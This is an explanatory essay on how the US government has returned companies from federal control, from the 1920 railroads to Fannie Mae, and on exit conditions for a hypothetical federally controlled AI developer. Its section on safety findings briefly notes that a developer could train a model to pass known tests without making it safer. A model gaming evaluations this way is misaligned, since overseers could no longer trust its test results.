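# Ending federal control of a company and returning it to private hands

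## What federal control is and what it means to end it

Federal control of a company means that the United States government possesses, owns or directs a private firm's business, whatever the legal form. The government has taken control of companies several times, usually during a war or a financial crisis, and has usually given it up later. It handed the railroads back to their owners in 1920, sold the freight railroad Conrail to the public in 1987, and sold its last shares in the insurer AIG in 2012 and in the carmaker General Motors in 2013. *Return* is the general word for the end of federal control, and it covers both giving the business back to its previous owners and selling it to new ones.

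A statute that takes control of a firm must also specify how control ends, and most of the argument is about that. An emergency usually settles whether to take the firm, but much less about what should happen afterwards, and legislators in a hurry can leave that open. In the Federal Control Act, which set the terms for the wartime railroads, U.S. Congress (1918) called the measure emergency legislation and disclaimed any view on future policy toward the "ownership, control, or regulation" of the lines.

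Once the emergency has passed, the former owners want the business back in good condition, the Treasury wants its money, and agencies that have come to rely on the firm want to keep some control over it. A statute can settle part of this conflict in advance. It can set an *exit condition*, which is the date, event or finding that requires control to end, and a method for valuing the firm on that day. It can also list the *residual rights*, which are the powers, assets or claims over the firm that the government keeps afterward.

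### Five forms of control

The steps involved in returning a company depend on what the government took. It took possession of the railroads but left the owners their title. In a proclamation of December 26, Wilson (1917) took possession and control of the country's railroads from noon on December 28 and put them under a Director General, William G. McAdoo. The companies' own boards, officers and employees went on running the trains in the companies' names, except where McAdoo ordered otherwise, and regular dividends could continue. Wilson stated that the proclamation did not impair the right of stockholders, bondholders and creditors to just compensation, and he provided for later returning lines to "the owners thereof".

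Three months later, U.S. Congress (1918) named the arrangement "Federal control" and defined it as the possession, use, control and operation of the lines. The *Transportation Act of 1920* (U.S. Congress, 1920) uses the same definition. Each company could receive a yearly payment for the use of its property, called the *standard return* ("return" here means a financial yield). The 1918 act capped this payment at the company's average operating income for the three years ended June 30, 1917, and anything the lines earned above the payment belonged to the United States.

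The government was therefore much like a tenant. It paid a kind of rent, kept any surplus, and had to return the property "in substantially as good repair" and with substantially as complete equipment as at the start. It could also charge the owners for improvements that were not properly its own expense. To end this kind of control, the government stops operating the lines and the yearly payment stops the same day. The owners then resume running the lines, and no sale is needed. Wilson used this form of control again in July 1918, when he took possession of the telegraph and telephone systems and put the Postmaster General in charge of them.

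Taking full title to property is different from taking control of it, and officials of the period knowingly did both. Twelve days before the railroad proclamation, Wilson took "title and possession" of land in Maryland and told the residents to leave by January 1. One week after the Federal Control Act, Congress authorized the President to acquire title to Hudson River docks owned by two companies tied to German shipping lines. An owner who loses title has at most a claim to money, unless a statute grants a claim to the property itself.

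The government has also taken over whole companies. During the Second World War, the Alien Property Custodian, the official who took over enemy property, could vest a company's shares in the government, making it their owner. The government seized 434 enemy companies during the war, by Time's count. The largest was General Aniline & Film, which made chemicals and camera equipment. The National Archives' *Office of Alien Property Records (RG 131)* lists some 2.5 million of its shares under a single vesting order. The government took the company in 1942 on the ground that its Swiss owners were a front for the German chemical group I.G. Farben. The Swiss disputed this for two decades before the two sides reached a compromise. The company kept operating throughout, so returning it to private hands meant finding a new owner for the shares.

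In the third form, the government creates the company. Congress set up Conrail in the 1970s to take over the lines of Penn Central and several other bankrupt railroads in the Northeast, and Conrail began running trains in April 1976. It combined some of the pieces it took over and abandoned others. Conrail itself had no earlier owner, so returning it to private hands could only mean selling it to private investors for the first time. The government chose a *public offering*, a sale of shares to the general public through investment banks.

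The fourth form, a shareholding, usually begins with a rescue. The government puts money into a failing company in exchange for shares or *warrants*, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If it holds enough shares, it can choose the directors. Control then ends gradually through a *sell-down*, in which the government sells its shares in several steps over months or years, as it did with AIG and General Motors. It can be hard to say exactly when control ended, because a government may still get its way with 30 percent of the votes but probably not with 5 percent.

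Shareholdings are also the most common form today. Fortune (2026) cited an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration held stakes in roughly 20 private companies through shares, warrants and *golden shares*. A golden share gives the government a veto over specified decisions without ordinary ownership. Many of these stakes fall short of control. A warrant carries no vote until the holder uses it to buy shares, and a veto over moving a headquarters does not let the government run the business.

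The fifth form is *conservatorship*, in which a federal agency runs a company while its shares remain outstanding. The Federal Housing Finance Agency placed the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in conservatorship in September 2008, and both were still there seventeen years later. The agency took over the powers of their directors, officers and shareholders, so investors could still trade the shares but could not vote out the management. In principle, ending the conservatorship is as easy as returning the railroads was, because the agency need only give those powers back. But the Treasury also took preferred shares and warrants for 79.9 percent of each company's common stock in exchange for its support. Until those claims are settled, the ordinary shareholders cannot know how much of each company they would own.

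| Form of control | Firm | Owner before | Owner after | Length of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession and use | Railroads | The railroad companies and their shareholders | The same | 2 years 2 months (1917–1920) |
| Full title | General Aniline & Film | Swiss holders of a 93.5% interest, which the government disputed | New investors | 23 years (1942–1965) |
| Company created by the government | Conrail | Shareholders of several bankrupt railroads | New public shareholders | 11 years (1976–1987) |
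| Shareholding | AIG | Public shareholders | The old shareholders with a much smaller part, and new ones | 4 years 3 months (2008–2012) |
| Shareholding | General Motors | Shareholders of the bankrupt company | New shareholders | 4 years 5 months (2009–2013) |
| Conservatorship | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Public shareholders | No return in the first 17 years | More than 17 years (from 2008) |

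The government returned the railroads to private hands soonest. It helped that their owners were still there to take them back, but the 1918 Act also limited how long federal control could last, and six cases are too few to tell how much each factor mattered.

### Returning a firm and selling it

A company returned to private hands may not go back to its previous owners. The railroads' shareholders got their lines back. When General Motors went bankrupt, however, a new company, with the Treasury as its largest owner, bought the working business, while the old shares stayed with the old company and became worthless. It is accurate to say in both cases that the government returned the company to the private sector, but that description leaves out who gained and who lost.

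Under the U.S. Code's *Return of property* section, which covers seized enemy property, the President may return the property itself "or the net proceeds thereof". A former owner with a good claim may therefore receive either the company or the money from its sale. The section permits a return but does not require one, so even a good claim does not by itself oblige the President to act.

When the government chooses to sell a company, the former owner may not get it back. The Dutch company AKU complained that two rayon makers, North American and Bemberg, really belonged to it. The government sold its controlling interests in them to Beaunit Mills, the highest of four bidders, for $17.1 million, and AKU was left with a minority interest. Time called the price a bargain and estimated that building equivalent plants would have cost over three times as much. The sale also came with limits on what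 Beaunit could do with the two companies' yarn. A promise of that kind, called a *covenant*, binds the company after its return to private hands, usually for a fixed number of years.

Sometimes a company under federal control ceases to exist separately before it can be returned. In 1942 the Custodian also seized the stock of General Dyestuff Corporation, some of whose stockholders were American citizens. In *J. Robert Bonnar et al. v. the United States*, a suit by former stockholders, Judge Durfee (1971) recounted that the Attorney General merged General Dyestuff into General Aniline in 1954, after an exchange of stock, and sold the General Aniline common stock in 1965 for more than $329 million. After the merger there was no separate General Dyestuff to return, whatever the merits of the stockholders' claim. Managers under federal control make such decisions in the ordinary course of business,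 and each one limits what can later be returned.

Handing a firm back is practical when the former owners are solvent and acceptable to the government and the firm is still roughly as it was when they lost it. The government charges no price, so the hard part is accounting for wear, improvements and what each side owes the other. A sale is suitable when bankruptcy has wiped out the former owners, when the government took the firm because of who owned it, or when the business has changed beyond recognition. A sale raises money but also leads to disputes over the price and who may bid. If a drafter writes only that the company "shall return to private ownership", whoever holds office at the time will choose between handing it back and selling it.

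### The parts of an AI developer

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which would move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. President Trump also reportedly discussed government stakes in AI companies with people in the industry that year. Neither idea had become law by August 28, 2026, when the Congressional Research Service reviewed both in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

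A government may control an AI developer without owning it. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in the Cairo Review, argued that the word "nationalization" obscures the practical questions of who holds the systems, who authorizes their release, who has access to them and who has the final say over their use. Government intervention ranges from reporting duties to formal seizure. In 2026, for example, the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. An order about one product leaves managers in charge of the rest of the business, so it falls short of federal control, and the government can end it simply by withdrawing the order. If officials decided every release, assigned the computing capacity and approved the customers, they would be directing the business even if no shares had changed hands. A statute that defined control only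 as ownership would provide no way to end that arrangement, because the arrangement would not count as control.

Whatever form federal control takes, the government must eventually return the business, and an AI developer is harder to return in its original condition than a railroad was. A railroad consisted largely of track, engines and stations, which an inspector could compare with their earlier condition. The nearest equivalent in an AI developer is computing capacity: the specialized chips, the buildings that house them and the power supply. The government can return the chips in good repair, but newer ones will have come out in the meantime, and a developer's ability to compete depends on how its chips compare with its rivals'. Much of the capacity may also belong to cloud companies, which rent it to the developer under contract.

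Contracts can expire or end early during federal control, and returning the company to private hands does not by itself bring back the partners it lost. The Cairo Review described the leading AI companies as embedded in cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and sales to businesses. Some agreements let the other side withdraw when control of a company changes, and a foreign customer may not want to buy from a firm that the US government runs.

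The government also cannot hand back the staff, because they are not property. Researchers who dislike working under federal direction can resign, and competitors will hire them. The Cairo Review judged that a nationalized laboratory in China could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing. Nobody has yet tested this on a large American developer. The railroads are a poor guide because the government ran every major line, so workers who wanted to stay in the trade had few other employers.

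The *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, can be copied like any file by anyone with access to them. Unlike a rail yard, which the government no longer had once it left, weights may stay with the government after it returns them to the developer, and with every agency and contractor that received a copy. Training data can be copied in the same way, and some of it belongs to publishers or customers who licensed it to the developer alone. For these assets, a return clause has little effect unless it also requires the government to delete its copies or openly allows it to keep them. The returned weights may also have lost much of their value, because a model that led the field when the government took control may be ordinary two years later.

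Trade secrets are the easiest part of a company to destroy. A developer knows which training methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, and the law protects such knowledge only while it stays secret. Suppose the government took control of two rival developers and had their engineers work together, much as McAdoo could run competing railroads as one system. The government could later return each company's buildings, chips and weights, but it could not make the engineers forget what they had learned about their rival's methods.

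Returning a company also requires that there be a definite company to return. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, on the blog Schneier on Security, proposed splitting those two developers into computing operations and product innovation, with the latter under public management like that of a national laboratory. Other developers are divisions of much larger companies. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the bill would require such companies to separate their AI and non-AI businesses. After either kind of separation, the former owner, much like the stockholders of General Dyestuff, would have a claim on a firm that no longer exists in the form it had before the government intervened.

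## Deciding what ends control and who makes the decision

An exit condition needs an event that ends federal control and a person who decides that the event has happened. Congress has worded the event in many ways, as the entries below show. When the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, Justice Felix Frankfurter attached to his opinion a list of eighteen statutes and amendments, passed between 1862 and 1951, that had let the government take industrial property. Eight of them had no expiry date.

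| Statute | Property | What ended control | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad and Telegraph Act, 1862 | Railroads and telegraph lines | The power lasted only as long as "necessary for the suppression of this rebellion" | Not specified |
| Food and Fuel Act, 1917 | Factories, mines and pipelines for necessities | Government operation "is not essential for the national security or defense" | The President |
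| Joint resolution of July 1918 | Telegraph, telephone, cable and radio systems | The end of "the present war" | Not specified; Congress repealed the resolution in July 1919 |
| Federal Water Power Act, 1920 | Licensed dams and power plants | The time that "may appear to the President to be necessary" | The President |
| Communications Act amendment, 1942 | Communications facilities | Six months after the war or threat of war, or a date set by both houses | The President or Congress |

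When federal control lasts as long as the President thinks necessary, the President both holds the property and decides when to return it, and the owner has almost no way to prove that control is no longer necessary. Congress tried to limit that discretion by setting a maximum period in the Federal Control Act of 1918 and a test of the plant's output in the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943.

### A limit counted from the peace treaty

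Section 14 of the 1918 act allowed federal control of the railroads to last for the war and "a reasonable time thereafter". Congress capped that additional time at one year and nine months from the day the President proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of the peace treaty.

This limit had no fixed date because it ran from an event that nobody could date in March 1918. The fighting stopped that November. The Senate then refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States made a separate peace with Germany, which the President proclaimed on November 14, 1921. Twenty-one months from that day would have ended in August 1923, almost five years after the armistice. The railroads returned to private control on March 1, 1920, so the limit was never reached, but it would have done little to stop a President who wanted to keep them longer.

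The President could also release railroads early. Until July 1, 1918, he could return any line he did not need. After that, he could release a single line only if its owners agreed, although he could still release all the lines together whenever he chose. The consent requirement protected weak railroads. A line that lost money under federal control cost the Treasury money, while its owners collected the standard return until the day of release. Without the July cutoff, officials could have returned the unprofitable lines one at a time and kept the profitable ones.

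McAdoo, the Director General, thought the period too short and wanted Congress to extend control by five years. As Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* recounts, his administration had spent about $600 million on improvements in 1918 before the armistice, under a legal authority based on wartime necessity, which he could no longer claim once the fighting stopped. He argued that he could hardly plan improvements for the whole system without the companies' cooperation, and that even with it, twenty-one months was too short to plan and carry them out. McAdoo was defending a system he had built, but the difficulty was real. An official who must soon hand over a property has little reason to invest in anything that takes ten years to pay off, and the owners have little reason to approve improvements they may later have to pay for.

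### Returning a plant when production recovers

In June 1943, the U.S. Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act over President Roosevelt's veto. The act allowed the President to seize a plant or mine if he found that a strike or other labor disturbance had interrupted production and would unduly delay the war effort. The government had to return it "as soon as practicable", and no later than sixty days after it regained the "productive efficiency" it had before the seizure. The government could make no new seizures after the President proclaimed the end of hostilities, and its authority to operate any plants it still held ended six months after the proclamation.

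The efficiency test appeals to drafters because it is tied to the reason for the seizure and output can be measured. But the act's wording left the baseline unclear, since a struck plant might have been producing nothing just before the government took possession. The act also did not specify who would decide that efficiency had returned.

The President filled both gaps by order. *Executive Order 9496* (Roosevelt, 1944) directed the Secretary of War to seize the plants of eight companies around Toledo, Ohio, and to give them up within sixty days "after he determines" that production had regained its level from before the interruptions. This baseline was more sensible than the one in the act. But the sixty days did not start until the official running the plants made that finding, and the order set no deadline for it.

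In Toledo this did no harm. The Secretary took the plants on November 4, 1944, the strike ended the next day, and he returned them on November 6. The U.S. Supreme Court opinion of 1952 includes a second appendix, which gives the dates of each seizure, and they vary widely:

| Property | Taken | Returned | Work stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo machine shops | November 4, 1944 | November 6, 1944 | Ended November 5 |
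| Cleveland Graphite Bronze | September 5, 1944 | November 8, 1944 | Ended September 5 |
| American Enka, North Carolina | February 18, 1945 | June 6, 1945 | Ended February 18 |
| Hughes Tool, Houston | September 2, 1944 | August 29, 1945 | None |
| Soft-coal mines | May 21, 1946 | June 30, 1947 | Several |

Workers at American Enka returned to work on the day of the seizure, but the government kept the plant for another fifteen weeks. This may have been lawful, because output can take time to recover after a strike, but the dates alone do not show whether the official was waiting for output to recover or for something else.

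Hughes Tool is harder to reconcile with the test. The appendix records no stoppage there, and during the seizure the government enforced a War Labor Board recommendation on union membership. No stoppage had reduced output, so there was no lost efficiency to restore, and on a literal reading the sixty days should have begun at once. The government held the plant for almost a year. It returned Hughes Tool and nine other listed properties in the last week of August 1945, shortly after Japan's surrender. The end of the war seems to have mattered more for these firms than any measurement of production.

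The legal time limit on federal control probably determined when the government returned the soft-coal mines. President Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities on December 31, 1946, and the act expired six months later, according to Chan Robles' *Act June 25, 1943, Ch. 144, 57 Stat. 163*. The government gave up the mines on June 30, 1947, as its authority ran out.

A recovery in output under government control is also weak evidence of what will happen afterwards. The government returned the coal mines on October 12, 1943, after holding them for more than five months. A new stoppage began that day, and the government took the mines again on November 1. Miners who would work for the government would not necessarily work for the owners on the old terms, and the efficiency test did not require the two sides to have settled.

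In other cases officials waited for a settlement. The government seized about half of the country's oil refining capacity on October 4, 1945, and the strike ended the next day. It began returning the refineries in December, when the owners agreed to an 18 percent wage increase. The seizure pressured the owners to accept terms, although the sixty-day rule did not require their agreement.

Owners could also have reasons to prolong control. Willcox and Landis (1948), in *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes*, described most wartime seizures as nominal. The company's president or another executive often became the government's manager, and the only visible changes could be a flag, some placards and a few military officers. They cited evidence that owners usually kept the profits while the government bore any losses, and warned that such terms could tempt an employer to let control continue.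 In a 1947 Virginia case, the state was running a ferry company's boats after a strike and had to return them once the company was "able and willing" to operate. The court refused to give the company all the profits, partly because doing so would have given it little incentive to resume operations.

For peacetime, Willcox and Landis proposed instead that control end when the employer and the union told the government manager that they had reached an agreement and could keep the service running. This condition fits the purpose of the seizure better than a production figure does, but it gives each side a veto over the company's return. It works only if both sides find control uncomfortable, so in the same article Willcox and Landis proposed denying the owners their profits and the workers a wage increase until they settled.

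In a typical Federal Register notice, an official determined that possession was "no longer necessary for the successful prosecution of the war" and ended it at 12:01 a.m. The usual paperwork did not mention efficiency. When the army withdrew, the company signed a release of claims against the government, so an owner who wanted the plant back quickly had a reason to give up claims for what had happened to it under government control.

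### The 2009 bills to force a sale

After the financial crisis of 2008, the government held company shares rather than plants. It had acquired many of them through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which Congress created that October to rescue the financial system. *Financial Assistance*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, listed eight companies in which the government held shares, including AIG, Citigroup, General Motors, Chrysler, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In the summer of 2009, members of Congress introduced several bills to make the government give up such holdings.

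Senator John Thune's bill, the *Government Ownership Exit Plan Act of 2009*, would have required the Treasury to dispose of its TARP ownership interests by July 1, 2010. The Secretary could have kept a particular holding for up to six more months by reporting to Congress that selling on time would significantly harm taxpayers and that waiting could reasonably be expected to recover the government's cost. He could have renewed the extension once, for another six months, making the last possible date about July 1, 2011. From April 2010, he would also have had to report monthly on his plans to sell.

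In the meantime, the bill would have banned executive branch officials from trying to influence a rescued company's choice of directors, plant closings, labor contracts or similar decisions, with a penalty of up to a year in prison. The ban would have given the government less reason to keep its votes, because it could not have used them to run the company.

The main argument against a forced date is that it would lower the sale price. If buyers know that the Treasury must sell by July 1, they can wait until June and offer less. A very large block of shares can also depress the market for the company's stock, and a rushed sale of a bank's shares may alarm its depositors. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which Congress had set up to monitor the rescue, asked how the Treasury would balance its wish to sell quickly against financial stability and the return to taxpayers. Thune's extensions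 dealt with only part of the problem, because the Secretary could delay a sale only where he expected to recover the cost. If a company was never going to repay its rescue, he would have had to sell on time even if waiting another year would have halved the loss.

The TARP Recipient Ownership Trust Act would have taken the decision away from the Treasury. The bill covered companies in which the government held at least 20 percent of the common equity, according to the Office of Senator Klobuchar, one of its sponsors. Under the House version (U.S. Congress, 2009), the Treasury could not have spent more TARP money until it moved its shares in the designated companies into a trust. The President would have appointed three trustees, independent of the government, to manage the shares, and they would have had until December 24, 2011, to sell them all. Under the Senate version of June 2009, the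 trustees could have held the shares past that date if they reported to Congress that selling would not maximize the company's profitability and the taxpayers' return (LegiList, *TARP Recipient Ownership Trust Act of 2009*, 2009).

That exception is wide, because a trustee with a duty to maximize the return can almost always argue that a share might be worth more next year. Under the House version, which came three months later, going past the date also depended on Congress, according to another summary on LegiList. The trustees therefore could not extend their mandate alone.

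Senator Lamar Alexander wanted the Treasury to give away its shares in General Motors and Chrysler instead of selling them. The *Auto Stock for Every Taxpayer Act* would have distributed the shares, within a year of each company's emergence from bankruptcy, to everyone who had filed a 2008 tax return on time. Alexander told the U.S. Congress that 154 million people would each get an equal number of shares, and that otherwise the government might own General Motors for years. A giveaway has no price, so it avoids the problem of a seller with a deadline. But the Treasury recovers nothing, and the company ends up with an enormous number of owners with tiny holdings. Alexander told the Tennessee radio station WPLN that so many owners could become a fan base for the next Chevrolet. His fellow Tennessee Republican Bob Corker told the station that he was still looking at the practicalities.

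Alexander's bill also had an unusual means of enforcement. The Secretary would have owed taxpayers the same duty a director owes shareholders, and anyone harmed by a breach could have asked a federal court for an order. Thune's bill would have let the Attorney General sue officials who interfered in management, but it gave no private person an express right to sue over a missed sale date.

None of these bills became law. ProPublica's *S.1242* (2009) lists no major action on Thune's bill after the day he introduced it, and all thirteen cosponsors were Republicans, then the minority party. The trust bill had sponsors from both parties, but LegiScan's *TARP Recipient Ownership Trust Act of 2009* (2009) shows that the Senate version went to the Banking Committee and no further. In January 2010 the Office of Senator Thune (2010) was still complaining that the Treasury had no clear plan for selling.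 The Treasury chose its own timing, selling its last AIG shares about a year after the trust bill's deadline and its last General Motors shares about two years after it.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and guarantee payment to the investors who finance the loans. They are in conservatorship under the Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008, which lets the Federal Housing Finance Agency take charge of a company for the purpose of "reorganizing, rehabilitating, or winding up" its affairs. As conservator, the agency may do what is necessary to put the company in "a sound and solvent condition". Congress set no deadline for ending a conservatorship, did not specify how to measure soundness, and did not require the agency to return a company that has become sound. Under the act, a conservatorship ends automatically only when the agency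 is appointed receiver, which leads to liquidation.

The company can ask a court to remove the conservator, but only within thirty days of the appointment. Otherwise the act bars courts from taking any action to "restrain or affect" the agency's use of its powers as conservator. Shareholders have sued for years over how the government used those powers, but their lawsuits have not ended the conservatorships.

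If profitability were the test, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have met it long ago. They drew about $191 billion from the Treasury, mostly in the first years, and have reported annual profits since 2012. They remain in conservatorship largely because of the agreement under which they got the money. In it, the Federal Housing Finance Agency promised not to end the conservatorship without the Treasury's consent, except by liquidation. The Treasury's preferred shares rank ahead of the ordinary shares, and a 2012 amendment gave the Treasury nearly all of the companies' profits. By 2019 the companies had paid it about $300 billion, but the agreement treated those payments as dividends, so they did not reduce what the companies owed on the preferred shares.

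The Treasury and the agency changed the terms in 2019 so that the companies could keep their earnings and build up capital. In exchange, the Treasury's claim, which ranks ahead of ordinary shareholders' claims, grew by a dollar for each dollar the companies kept. By the end of 2024 the Treasury's claim was about $340 billion, while the companies' combined net worth was a little over $150 billion. The agency's capital rule required roughly twice that net worth, and the Treasury's preferred shares do not count as common equity under the rule. The companies therefore need outside investors, who will first want to know how much of its claim the Treasury will keep, convert into ordinary shares or write off.

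In January 2021 the Treasury and the agency agreed that a company could leave federal control without the Treasury's consent once it had settled the main lawsuits and held common equity of at least 3 percent of its assets. They restored the consent requirement in January 2025, before either company had qualified. Congress voted on neither change, and an exit condition set by agreement between two parts of the executive branch lasts only as long as both want to keep it.

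Members of Congress had tried to set an end date or require a plan. Thune's 2009 bill would have given the Treasury ninety days to submit a plan for ending the conservatorships and all direct government ownership. In a floor speech, *Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010*, Thune (2010) supported an amendment by three fellow Republicans to wind down the conservatorships. The Senate rejected the amendment. By then the two companies were supporting much of the mortgage market, so legislators who voted for an end date risked making home loans more expensive when it arrived.

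In May 2025 President Trump said he was seriously considering taking Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac public. News reports that August described a possible sale of 5 to 15 percent of the shares by the end of the year, which might raise about $30 billion. No sale took place in 2025, and a sale would not by itself have ended federal control, since the government could sell a minority of the shares and leave the conservator in charge. Both companies were still in conservatorship in January 2026, when Trump called for $200 billion of mortgage bond purchases to lower interest rates and the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency said the companies would make them. A President who can direct purchases on that scale without an appropriation from Congress has a reason to keep the companies in conservatorship.

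### Choosing a condition for an AI developer

A statute that puts an AI developer under federal control could end that control on a set date, by a vote of Congress, when a declared emergency ends, or after a finding that the technology is safe.

A fixed end date takes effect without a certificate. It is also the easiest condition to enforce in court, because after that day the government has no authority to hold the business. The steel decision of 1952 shows that judges will order a President to give up property held without authority. The date should be a calendar day or a set number of months from the day of taking. The railroad limit of 1918 shows the risk of counting from a later event.

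Both sides can still exploit a fixed end date. Officials who know that control ends in March can copy the model weights in February, or put off buying new chips that will benefit only the owners. They can also return the company on time but keep directing it through contracts and release orders. Owners can withhold cooperation until the date arrives. The larger weakness is that whoever sets the date has to guess how long the danger will last. A wrong guess could return the firm during the emergency, or so late that it has already lost its staff and customers.

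If control lapses unless Congress renews it, the guess only has to hold for a year or so. Members would vote on renewal with whatever information the administration gives them, and a court could enforce a lapse as easily as a fixed end date. Congress seems to renew such powers often. According to Frankfurter's list, it extended the 1940 power to seize defense plants from May 1945 to March 1947, and it extended the 1950 power to requisition property twice within its first year. Congressional leaders can attach a renewal to a spending bill that members are afraid to defeat. If the company were an AI developer, much of the evidence about what its models can do would be secret, and the officials who wanted the renewal would control access to it.

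The default when Congress does nothing matters more than how often Congress votes. If control continues until Congress ends it, Congress must pass a law to do so. The 1943 act let Congress end the seizure power by a resolution of both houses without the President's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled out one-house vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) and soon applied the same rule to two-house resolutions that bypass the President. A President who wanted to keep the company could therefore veto the law, and a third of either house plus one member could then keep control going. If control instead lapses unless Congress renews it, a majority of either house can end it by declining to act.

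Tying control to a declared emergency lets the President decide when control ends. A 1916 law allowed seizure of the railroads "in time of war", and Truman used it in May 1948, almost three years after the fighting had stopped. Willcox and Landis explained that the war technically continued because the United States had not yet signed peace treaties. Truman used the law again in August 1950 and held the railroads for almost twenty-one months. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, modern emergencies expire after a year unless the President renews them by publishing a notice. Presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's November 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades.

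Courts give an owner little help here. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the Supreme Court left it to the political branches to decide when a war was over, and a judge would probably treat the end of an AI emergency the same way. The emergency might also have no natural end. Officials can date the end of a cyberattack and the repair of its damage, but a declaration that rests on competition with another country's developers could justify control for as long as that country has any. A statute that uses this condition should name the incident or threat that justified control, so that a President must at least make a new declaration to rely on a new one.

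### Why a safety finding may never come

If the government took a firm because its technology was dangerous, keeping control "until the technology is safe" seems the most natural condition. Like the 1943 efficiency test, it makes the return depend on solving the original problem. Officials could look up a struck factory's earlier output and try to restore it, but an AI developer taken because its models were dangerous has no earlier safe condition to restore. Someone has to decide what "safe" means, and the people already in control are in the best position to do so.

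Tests also cannot prove that no user will ever get a model to help plan an attack or escape its restrictions, because testers can try only some of the possible requests, tools and circumstances. A failed test can show that the model is capable of these things, but even ten thousand passed tests only reduce the worry, so an official who does not want to certify can always ask for more.

By the time evaluators finish with one model, the developer may have trained a more capable one that needs its own evaluation. If the finding must cover all of the company's technology, the evaluations never end. If it covers only the model that led to the seizure, officials may have to return a company whose newest model nobody has examined. The danger also depends on things outside the company, such as how well hospitals and power companies defend their networks. A model that was acceptable one year could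 become unacceptable the next because someone discovered a new use for it.

The official's own incentives make a favorable finding less likely. People will ask who signed the certificate if a disaster follows the developer's return, whereas much of the harm that an unnecessary year of control does to shareholders, customers and researchers is invisible. An agency that uses the company's models in its own work has a further reason to wait. But a President who is friendly with the owners could demand a quick certificate, and a developer that knows the tests in advance can train its model to pass them without making it safer in general.

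Independent certifiers would reduce the conflict of interest, much as the 2009 trust bill would have moved the decision about selling from the Treasury to outside trustees. They would need access to the weights, enough computing capacity to run their own tests, and staff who had not recently worked for the company or its rivals. Few people with the right knowledge would qualify. An independent panel would also still share the fear of blame.

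If the statute set a deadline for the finding, a court could order the official to meet it. A court would be much less willing to overrule an official who had decided that a model was not safe, because judges usually defer to agencies on technical predictions and some of the evidence would be classified. Even the deadline might be unenforceable if Congress copied the bar on court orders from the 2008 housing statute.

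A drafter can put the burden of justifying continued control on the government. The statute could require the company's return on a fixed date unless a named official certifies that a particular danger remains, describes the tests that show it, and explains why an order covering only the model would not be enough. Each certificate could last six months, with a limit on the number of renewals. A judge could then check whether the official had signed the certificate on time and addressed the required points, without having to decide whether the model is safe. But the government might return a dangerous developer because an agency missed a deadline or its testers failed to find a flaw. A power to restrict the release of a specific model would reduce that risk.

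## Returning the railroads to their owners in 1920

The Federal Control Act of March 1918 set most of the financial terms for returning the railroads, including what the owners would earn during federal control, who would pay for improvements, and the condition in which the government had to hand the lines back. It contained no procedure for the return, and Congress spent 1919 arguing about whether and how to create one.

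### What the 1918 act promised

U.S. Congress (1918) let the President agree with each company on a standard return no higher than its average income in three earlier years. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroad rates, calculated the average, and its figure was final for the agreement. Using past income kept the calculation simple and protected owners from the risks of wartime traffic. But it was a poor measure for some companies, such as one that had been in receivership or had just paid for improvements that were not yet earning anything. If the average was "plainly inequitable" for such a company, the President could agree on another amount.

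A company could refuse the President's offer and have its claim heard by three referees appointed by the Commission. In the meantime, the government could pay it up to 90 percent of the estimated compensation. If the two sides still disagreed, either could go to the Court of Claims, where the referees' figure stood unless someone rebutted it. A company that turned out to have received too much owed the difference with 6 percent interest.

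The President could order a company to add track or terminals or to buy locomotives and cars. He could advance the money from a $500 million fund and charge the company interest. The company would keep the improvement after the return, so Congress generally wanted the company to bear the cost. In exchange, the yearly payment it received rose by a percentage of what it had spent itself on approved improvements. A company that believed an ordered improvement had caused it a loss could also take that claim to the referees.

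To judge whether a line was returned in as good repair as when federal control began, the two sides had to consider both the company's maintenance spending in the same three years and the property's condition at the beginning and end of control. Congress did not specify which should prevail if the spending matched but the condition did not. This omission later led to hundreds of millions of dollars in claims.

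### The choice in 1919

Walker D. Hines, who succeeded McAdoo as Director General, supported McAdoo's proposal for five more years of federal control, which would have tested a unified national system in peacetime. Dixon (1922), in *Railroads and Government*, saw some merit in such a test because he doubted that the companies would cooperate once they were rivals again. But each company would have kept collecting the same payment no matter how well its lines ran, while its debt to the government for improvements kept growing. Dixon thought that after five years the companies could not have carried that debt on their own, and nationalization would have been the obvious solution.

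Five more years would also have made the companies harder to separate. According to Financial History (2024), the government reallocated some 850,000 freight cars and pooled the railroads' equipment during the war. It also ran trains of one company over the tracks and into the terminals of another. Each company would have to gather its cars and rebuild its organization before it could operate alone.

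The railroad unions proposed public ownership under the Plumb Plan, which their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, had drawn up. The government would have bought the railroads and leased them to a national corporation with no capital of its own. The President would have appointed five of the corporation's fifteen directors, the employees would have chosen five, and the operating officials would have chosen the other five. After expenses and fixed charges, the government and the workforce would have split any surplus equally. Whenever the government's half came to more than 5 percent of gross revenue, the Commission would have had to cut rates.

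The plan's weak point was its board. Employees and officials would have chosen ten of the fifteen directors, the board would have made the final decision in labor disputes, and wages would have come out of revenue before anyone calculated a surplus. Dixon rejected the charge that the scheme was Soviet, but he doubted that the workforce would run the lines efficiently enough to make it profitable. The plan had almost no influence on Congress.

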